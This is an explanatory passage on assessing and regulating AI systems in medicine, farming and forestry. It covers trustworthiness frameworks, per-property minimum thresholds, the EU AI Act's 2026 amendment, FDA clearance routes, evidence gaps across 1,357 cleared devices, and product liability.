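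**ALTAI**, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, comes from the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines. A team answers questions about each of the seven requirements, and a web tool gives recommendations based on the answers. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, point out that ALTAI does not check whether the answers are true. Many of the robustness questions concerned cyberattacks, which were irrelevant to the offline devices the researchers were assessing. They still consider the list a good way to find areas that need a closer look.

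**The NIST framework** (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists desirable characteristics similar to the EU's and adds validity and reliability. It divides the work into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibilities (govern), describes the system's setting and the people it affects (map), tests the system (measure), and decides which risks to reduce or accept and whether to go ahead at all (manage). NIST lets each organisation choose how much risk is tolerable, so two hospitals could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same sepsis alert. There is little published evidence on whether organisations that adopt it end up with better systems.

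**Z-Inspection** is the work of an international group of volunteers. They first check for conflicts of interest, choose experts and agree on what to assess. The experts then imagine how people would use the system, ask the owner for evidence and list problems in their own words. Next they match each problem to the EU's seven requirements, and finally recommend what to do. Vetter and colleagues found that teams of 10 to 20 worked best. In one assessment, of a system that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients, more than 40 experts raised over 50 issues, too many for one person to keep track of.

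The heathland assessment is the closest of these to forestry. The Dutch province of Fryslân wanted to know where grass was replacing heather, a sign of nitrogen pollution. Boonstra and colleagues found that the developers had counted the model and an ecologist as agreeing whenever both put grass cover above 50% or both put it below. A prediction of no grass would therefore count as correct where the ecologist had recorded 30%. Neighbouring areas could also be split between the training and test data, which may have inflated the results further. Ecologists map the area by hand only every 12 years, so nobody could yet measure robustness reliably. The assessors concluded that the model could add to the ecologists' maps but not replace them. They recommended having two ecologists do the next survey, one of them without seeing the model's output.

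A more recent case shows why it helps to assess explanations and accuracy together. Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, applied Z-Inspection and a human-rights assessment to a tool that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes by using Shapley values to show how much each gene contributes. They cite research finding that genetic scores alone predict disease poorly, partly because they leave out lifestyle. A clear explanation could therefore give a patient too much confidence in a weak prediction. The developers also trained and tested the tool on people of East Asian descent, so its results may not hold for others.

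FUTURE-AI is more specific because it covers only medicine. Over two years and seven rounds of feedback, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 recommendations, each with less than 5% disagreement. Some of these recommendations apply more strongly to systems in use than to research prototypes. For both, testing on outside data is "highly recommended", while testing explanations with users is only "recommended".

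The experts had disagreed about two safeguards. Many considered systematic testing against adversarial attacks a matter for cybersecurity specialists, and clinical evaluation by third parties seemed impractical for poorer hospitals. They agreed on the final list partly because it left out or softened the points that divided them. The guideline also sets few numerical limits. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* treats the guideline mainly as a way to anticipate what a system will need, since there is still little evidence from everyday use of AI in dental imaging.

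An **assurance case** is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety. For the driverless mowing tractor, the main claim might be that it will not hit anyone while mowing a fenced field at 8 km/h. Three smaller claims could support this: it detects a kneeling person at least 5 metres away, it can stop within 3 metres, and it stops if a sensor fails. Each claim needs test results to support it. A reviewer then looks for gaps, such as brakes tested only on dry ground.

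*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how to build a safety case for a learned model in six stages, which cover the model's role in the machine, requirements, data, training, testing and installation. If a test fails, the developers go back to an earlier stage. The process calls for 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in front of a car. The system ran only in a simulator and under a narrow range of conditions, which suggests that a safety case for a tractor in a real field would take a lot of work. Complete published safety cases for farm or forest machines are hard to find.

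Regulators can use assurance cases to decide whether work may start. Operators of British offshore oil platforms, for instance, must wait until the regulator has accepted their safety case.

THEMIS 5.0 is an EU research project that builds software to help users judge an AI system. Ruston McAleer and Borotis (2026) describe its tools in *ERCIM News*. One checks how reliable the model is for an individual case as well as on average. The Fairness Evaluator indicates whether a gap between groups seems to come from the data, the model or the circumstances. Spyderisk maps how a fault in one part of a system could cause harm in another, and the Persona Analyser identifies which properties matter most to a user.

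The project is testing these tools in health care, ports and journalism, but not on farms or in forests. Clinicians asked for help telling real medical differences from bias, and port operators worried that software might favour certain companies. The article gives no measurements of whether people made better decisions with the tools.

### Why one overall score fails

Averaging the five scores can hide a serious weakness from a buyer comparing products. Suppose a sepsis alert scores 0.95 on robustness, explainability, privacy and safety but only 0.3 on security. Its average is (4 × 0.95 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.82. A competitor that scores 0.8 on all five properties averages 0.80, so a buyer who relied on the average would choose the first product, even though an intruder could easily shut it down.

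Giving security twice the weight of the other properties lowers the average to 0.73, but the weakness is still hard to see. The result also depends on how assessors divide up the properties. If they split explainability into two items and the alert scores 0.95 on both, its average rises to 0.84 without any change to the system. The scores also measure different things, so an AUC of 0.95 isn't equivalent to the 95% a team gave itself on a questionnaire.

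Averaging lets a strength make up for a weakness. That is reasonable for a slightly slower alert with slightly better explanations, but good explanations do not help a patient whose alert an attacker has switched off. It is safer to set a minimum for each property and reject any system that falls below any of them. With a minimum of 0.7, the alert in the example fails on security and the competitor passes. The buyer can then weigh the remaining differences openly. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessors, similarly judges each area of risk separately before comparing across properties.

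Users' priorities, such as those the Persona Analyser collects, belong in the later step, because a doctor who cares little about security still needs a secure system.

Minimums are also difficult to use, because someone has to choose them and test results are uncertain. If an alert catches 65 of 100 septic patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 55% to 74%, so the test does not show that it meets a minimum of 60%. The hospital can test the alert on more patients or accept the uncertainty, but it should decide which before it sees the result.

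### The three systems assessed

The table applies this approach to the three invented systems. The thresholds are examples, and a real hospital, farm or forest owner would need to set its own.

| System and requirement | Test | Threshold | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis alert:** robustness | Run it silently on the hospital's own patients for six months | Catches 60% of septic patients, both over 69 and younger; 15% of flagged stays involve sepsis | Senior doctor for sepsis care |
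| Explainability | Ask 30 nurses how a changed reading would affect an alert | 80% of answers correct | Head nurse |
| Privacy | An outside tester tries to tell whose records were in the training data | Right at most 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50% | Data protection officer |
| Security | Hired testers try to break in and change scores | No serious flaw left unrepaired | Head of IT security |
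| Safety | Switch the alert off without warning during a drill | Staff notice within 15 minutes and start manual checks | Patient safety officer |
| **Mastitis warning:** robustness | A vet examines every cow on several farms | Catches 80% of clinical cases; 20% of warnings are right | Supplier's head of testing |
| Explainability | Farmers look up why a cow is on the list | They find her recent readings within a minute | Supplier's product manager |
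| Privacy | Read the contract and export a year of data | No sharing without consent; another program can read the files | Farmer, with a legal adviser |
| Security | Disconnect the farm from the internet for a day | Milking and warnings continue | Supplier's security engineer |
| Safety | Unplug a sensor | The farmer gets a fault message before the next milking | Farmer |
| **Tree-stress model:** robustness | Visit 400 random crowns in a forest not used in training | 80% right overall, 70% for each common species | Forest manager |
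| Explainability | Open 50 flagged crowns on the map | Each shows the photograph, its date and the model's confidence | Developer |
| Privacy | Try to open the map from an outsider's account | No access | Owner's data manager |
| Security | Alter a copy of the model file | The software refuses to load it | Developer |
| Safety | Check 50 felling orders based on the map | A forester visited the stand every time | Forester in charge |

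The sepsis alert has to catch the smallest share of cases, although missing one does the most harm. Nurses and doctors also check for sepsis themselves, and requiring the alert to catch more cases would probably cause more false alerts than they could handle. The mastitis warning has to catch a larger share because a farmer with a milking robot may not examine a cow unless the system flags her. Many false alarms are acceptable for mastitis because checking an udder takes a few minutes.

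The tree-stress model can be wrong about one crown in five because a forester visits each tree before anyone fells it, so the visit rule allows no exceptions. The privacy tests differ because the sepsis model could reveal a patient's diagnosis, while a farmer mainly needs control over business data and a forest owner needs to keep timber buyers from seeing the finished map.

Each person responsible must be able to stop the system from going into use. A single farmer has too few sick cows to check whether the system reaches 80% sensitivity, so the supplier has to arrange that test across several farms. Because the supplier profits from a good result, the vet who examines the cows should be independent of the supplier.

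The thresholds may conflict. Suppose the outside tester identifies members of the sepsis alert's training data 62% of the time. The developer retrains the model with differential privacy, which cuts the figure to 53%. But the retrained model catches only 54% of septic patients over 69, so each version fails one test.

Vetter and colleagues sort such conflicts into true dilemmas, dilemmas in practice and false dilemmas. A false dilemma has an option that satisfies both requirements. The hospital might keep the original model on its own computers and let only its records software use it, so that outsiders cannot send it the queries the attack needs. The tester would then have to repeat the test under those conditions. More data might solve the conflict later, which would make it a dilemma in practice. If no solution exists, the hospital's managers have to choose which requirement to relax and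 record why. The EU guidelines call for this kind of record under accountability.

### Criticisms and replies

Many assessments have no consequences. An organisation can fill in ALTAI, score badly and release the system anyway. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that Z-Inspection depends on the system's owner cooperating in good faith, and that an owner could withhold information or ignore the advice. The volunteers also lacked the time and specialists to review code or test security, so a favourable report does not mean that a system can resist an attack.

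Supporters reply that a thorough discussion can improve a system even when nobody is forced to act. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) praises Z-Inspection for resisting simplification and says that it has improved designs and increased trust, but the evidence it cites comes from the method's developers. In one case, two experts disagreed about a tool for detecting skin cancer, and the discussion led the tool's developers to reconsider its main purpose. A questionnaire would probably not have prompted them to do so. A hospital can also give an assessment consequences by making payment depend on the result.

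Others object that the principles are too vague to test. Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden argue in *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* (2020) that the EU's guidance leaves too much to local discretion to promote trustworthy AI worldwide. Kowald and colleagues find that technical requirements such as robustness have established measures, while human-centred ones need judgements about ethics, law and culture. Some discretion is unavoidable, since a sensible threshold for a sepsis alert would be wrong for a mastitis warning. The danger is that a developer will choose the threshold after seeing the score. Publishing the threshold and the test in advance would prevent this without requiring everyone to use the same threshold.

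The third criticism concerns power. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and concluded that researchers often emphasise technical precision over social questions. They describe trustworthiness as a contested idea shaped by those with the power to define it. On a farm, a mastitis warning system could pass every technical test even though its contract lets the supplier raise the price each year and keep the herd's historical data if the farmer leaves.

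The heathland assessment shows how this can happen even with a careful method. The assessors agreed at the start that the province would not use the map to trace where nitrogen came from, and they warned that using it to decide on business licences would need special consideration. These are the uses that could put a livestock farmer out of business. Limiting the scope made the work manageable, but the assessment barely covers what would happen to farmers if the province later decided to use the map in these ways.

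Z-Inspection's developers have added a requirement to avoid concentrating power, which is not among the EU's seven. None of the five systems they had assessed by 2023 was a product for farmers, so it is unclear how much difference the requirement would make to such products. A dairy cooperative could find out by commissioning an assessment of a product, including its price and data terms, before its members sign up for it.

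## Legal requirements and the evidence behind approved systems

The law can require what voluntary frameworks only recommend, but what it requires depends more on the product than on the model inside it. The same kind of image-recognition network could look for tumours in a scan, people in front of a harvester or blight on a potato leaf. In the EU, the tumour detector needs an independent check before sale and the harvester system usually does too, but the blight detector can be sold without anyone testing whether it works.

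### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses with little or no risk. Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list, which includes scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to check the product.

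The company that provides a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, build in logging and human oversight, and report serious incidents. The system must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. The Act gives no figures, so it does not specify whether a sepsis alert may miss 40% of septic patients. The hospital or company that uses the system must follow its instructions and assign competent people to supervise it.

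The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for uses on the list. A patient treated after a sepsis alert would not normally have this right.

### The 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties had begun. Reports give different adoption dates because they refer to different steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is officially dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

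The compliance deadline is now 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The table shows what this means for five products.

| Product | Main product law | How the AI Act's high-risk rules reach it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Medical Device Regulation | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless harvester | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Through requirements the Commission must add to machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
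| Driverless tractor | Tractor type-approval | Through future changes to the type-approval rules | No date set |
| Crop-advice app | None specific to its advice | They don't | – |
| Tree-stress map | None specific to its advice | They don't | – |

**The sepsis alert** is a medical device in its own right. EU law requires software that informs diagnosis or treatment to be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise for this work. The maker must also evaluate the clinical evidence, though this does not always require a new trial. The AI Act's requirements apply as well.

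To limit the overlap, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can reduce for particular products. It may reduce a duty only where product law protects people at least as well. It cannot reduce the duties of hospitals that use a system.

TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September that a separate reform of medical-device law could remove medical devices from most of the AI Act. That reform is not yet law. On 3 December, Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The same day, TÜV-Verband said that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The association has a commercial interest because it represents companies that sell such checks, but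 its point about independence still deserves an answer.

**The driverless harvester** falls under machinery law, which the amendment removed from the AI Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, covering the Act's technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. The amendment does not require the Commission to carry over users' duties. A manufacturer will therefore have to make a harvester that someone can supervise, but the forest company's duty to provide a competent supervisor will have to come from other law, such as workplace safety rules.

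The amended definition of a safety component covers any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and any whose failure would endanger them. A camera that detects people qualifies, but software that only chooses the most fuel-efficient route does not. Automatic steering probably qualifies even if the manufacturer sells it as a convenience, because a steering fault could kill someone.

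The Machinery Regulation requires an independent check for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is unclear whether this covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory, because a manufacturer could argue that such a model doesn't evolve.

**A driverless tractor** needs type-approval, in which a national authority approves a model of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. Lawmakers wrote the type-approval rules with a human driver in mind. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adds relevant rules for tractors, but it has a deadline only for machinery. A mower mounted on the tractor and many field robots count as machinery, so two machines in the same field could have to meet different AI requirements.

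### Advice apps and forest maps

Crop advice and forest mapping are not on the list of high-risk uses, and neither is normally a safety component. If the crop app is a chatbot, the supplier has to make sure users are told they are dealing with AI. Data-protection, consumer and data-access laws may also apply, but none requires the supplier to show that the advice improves a harvest.

The mastitis warning probably falls outside these requirements too. EU medical-device law covers only devices for people. The warning may be part of a milking robot, which is machinery, but it is meant to detect sick animals, not to stop the robot from injuring people.

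Similar software can become high-risk if its use changes. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so if a forest company used harvester data to rank its drivers, the system would probably be high-risk. The list also includes systems that dispatch firefighters or set priorities among emergencies. Wildfire cameras could fall into this group, although a supplier might argue that its software only does preparatory work for an analyst's decision, which the Act exempts in some cases.

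The map itself can also have serious consequences without being high-risk under the Act. If an owner fells a healthy stand because of it, the loss may take decades to repair. But the Act mainly covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a bad investment in timber usually doesn't affect any of these.

### Was the delay justified?

The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and the late setup of the national authorities and inspection arrangements that companies would need. Without standards, a developer has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and two inspectors may disagree.

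The standards have been slow to arrive. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one written to support the Act, and Digital Policy Alert records that it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when it was still the only one. Authorities presume that a company following such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work, so a company could follow it carefully and still sell a sepsis alert that misses most patients with sepsis.

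Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels only gave itself more time. Her criticism is fair for the listed uses, which gained 16 months while their main requirements stayed much the same, but less so for machinery, which now follows a different route. TÜV-Verband, by contrast, worries that simplification will go too far.

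The delay probably harms patients less than it harms people affected by the listed uses, because medical-device law already applies. A less noticed rule may matter more in hospitals. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

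This spares companies from having to recertify old products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve a weak model. Redesigning Epic's sepsis model improved its results at all four health systems that tested both versions. A company with a similar model in Europe might put off such a redesign because it would then have to meet the full set of duties.

Two other changes affect people who supervise AI. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. Hospitals may also use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, under strict conditions and only when no other data would do. This removes one obstacle to subgroup checks, but it does not require anyone to make them.

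### Clearance by similarity in the United States

Most medical AI in the United States reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The new device needs the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Of the 691 AI devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 took this route. Only three went through premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

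Comparison with a predicate is quick, and it makes sense when the predicate is well tested and the change is small. But the predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so small losses can add up. If reviewers accept a sensitivity two percentage points below the predicate's each time, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five generations, even though no single drop looks alarming.

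Some devices reach the market with no reported test on patients or their data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of the devices it examined had no reported clinical testing and relied on similarity to their predicate devices. Another 68.6% had a reported analysis of past cases, and 8.6% had a reported formal clinical trial.

**Planned changes.** A one-time clearance doesn't account for a model that needs regular retraining. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan states what the manufacturer may change, how it will test each change and what could go wrong. For the sepsis alert, it might allow retraining on a hospital's own patients if the new version still catches at least 60% of septic patients in each age group, over and under 69. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.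 The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for changes that the provider specified at the first assessment.

Such a plan is only as good as its tests. If it checked only average accuracy, the manufacturer could release a version that was less accurate for older patients than the previous one and still be within its approval.

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional rather than a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

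A tool that lists treatment guidelines for a doctor to compare could qualify. The sepsis alert probably would not, because a nurse has little time to examine the reasons behind a score. The rule about reviewing the basis also depends on people noticing bad reasons when they can see them. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did not reliably help clinicians notice bad reasons.

### The UK's National Commission

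The UK still relies on medical-device regulations from 2002, which let the makers of much medical software declare their own products compliant. In September 2025 the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. The commission issued its recommendations in September 2026.

Its work covered how to modernise the rules, keep patients safe as AI changes after approval, and divide responsibility among regulators, companies, health organisations and individual clinicians. The recommendations do not change the law. Until the government and the MHRA act on them, a hospital that buys a sepsis alert has to work out much of the division of responsibility in its contract.

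### What researchers found about 1,357 devices

Clearance shows that a device met a legal standard, not that patients do better with it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (*PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for evidence of patient benefit for every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
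|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested mainly on a patient outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial sets out its plan first and then follows new patients. The researchers counted a trial as measuring a patient outcome only if its main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for benefit, three measured processes such as work efficiency, and three measured a patient outcome. The researchers do not report whether patients did better in those last three trials, so a system tested in a prospective trial has not necessarily been shown to help patients.

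Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the linked trials, while cardiology had 126 devices and 12 trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup, three of them by race or ethnicity.

The search probably missed trials. The researchers used software to collect links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, from the FDA's summaries of cleared devices, but they could not open every summary. Each summary describes the evidence at the time of clearance, so it may not link to trials that began later. It may also not link to trials registered only in another country. The researchers separately searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names and outcome words, but this would miss papers that used a different name for the product.

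The Swedish mammography trial shows how this could happen. It tested Transpara, which the FDA first cleared before the trial began, so the original summary could not have linked to the trial's results. Even if the search had found the trial, its main measure, cancers that appear between screenings, might not have counted as a patient outcome.

The count of 34 may also be slightly too high, since the study's breakdown classes four of these trials as retrospective, meaning they used past cases. The study didn't compare AI devices with devices that do not use AI, so its figures can't show whether AI devices are worse tested than others.

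The review of 691 devices found somewhat higher shares, with at least some prospectively collected data reported for 53 (8%) and a randomised trial for six. The two reviews do not contradict each other, because prospective data need not come from a registered trial. Together they strongly suggest that evidence of benefit to patients is rare, even if 0.2% is too low.

### Does every device need an outcome trial?

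Abulibdeh and colleagues propose gathering evidence in stages. Before clearance, a company would test its device on varied past data. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 people, and afterwards a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes.

Testing in stages is sensible, but the number of patients should depend on the size of the effect a trial needs to detect. If 10% of septic patients die and an alert cuts this to 9%, a trial would need about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of 2,000 would have that chance only if the death rate fell to about 6.5%, so it could easily miss the benefit of a useful alert.

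For some devices, such a trial would also measure the wrong outcome. Software that removes noise from a scan or measures the volume of a heart chamber affects a patient's survival only indirectly. Comparing its measurements with a trusted reference, and then checking that doctors read the result correctly, is more informative. The study's definition treats accuracy as a stand-in for benefit, which is right for an alert but too strict for a measuring tool.

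Trials are most justified when a device changes who gets treated. More accurate detection can lead to needless treatment, and a good model can make little difference if doctors ignore it. Tests on stored records reveal neither problem. A hospital can sometimes get this evidence without a separate trial, for instance by introducing an alert on randomly chosen wards first and comparing their patients with those on other wards. The manufacturer may have replaced the model before the results arrive, but waiting until a model stops changing would leave most versions untested.

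### Evidence for farm and forest products

No comparable count exists for farming or forestry, partly because there is no public list of approved products. EU law requires a pesticide manufacturer to show, usually with field trials, that its product works, but it requires no such evidence for an app that advises farmers when to spray that pesticide. Machinery law covers whether a harvester is safe, but not whether it selects the right trees.

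Independent tests of commercial products exist, such as the study of mastitis warnings on German farms, but trials that compare outcomes in herds with and without a system are very hard to find. Such a trial would count sick cows, antibiotic treatments and lost milk. It should often be easier to run than a medical trial, since a supplier could install its system in half of a group of similar herds and see the result within a year or two.

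Forest maps are harder to test because their effect on the forest takes so long to appear. A supplier could still test whether foresters with the map find more stressed trees per day than foresters without it. This would not prove that the map improves the forest by 2060, but it would test the claim that the map saves foresters walking.

### Who pays when advice fails

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Breaches of the AI Act could therefore help a patient win a case.

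The Directive gives farmers much less protection. It covers injury, so a worker hit by a driverless tractor could claim. But it excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for professional purposes, so it would not normally cover a dairy cow that dies after a missed warning or a wheat crop ruined by bad advice. For such losses, the farmer has to rely on the contract or on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The contract may also exclude them, as the John Deere agreement shows.

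When a doctor is sued, courts generally ask whether a reasonable doctor would have acted the same way, so the doctor may be liable for following a wrong alert or for ignoring a right one. A hospital can also be liable if it bought an unsuitable system or gave nobody time to check it. In the United States, premarket approval protects manufacturers from many claims under state law, while 510(k) clearance generally does not. Patients may therefore find it easier to sue if they were harmed by a 510(k) device, which is less thoroughly tested.

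A contract can settle some of this in advance. A dairy farmer could ask for a refund if the system detects fewer than 80% of clinical cases in an agreed test, and for access to its logs after a dispute. One farmer has little power to get such terms, but a cooperative buying for 200 herds might get them. For a forest map, the contract should also state the date of the images and the regions where the supplier tested the model. Otherwise, an owner who fells the wrong stand would struggle to show that the map was defective rather than out of date.
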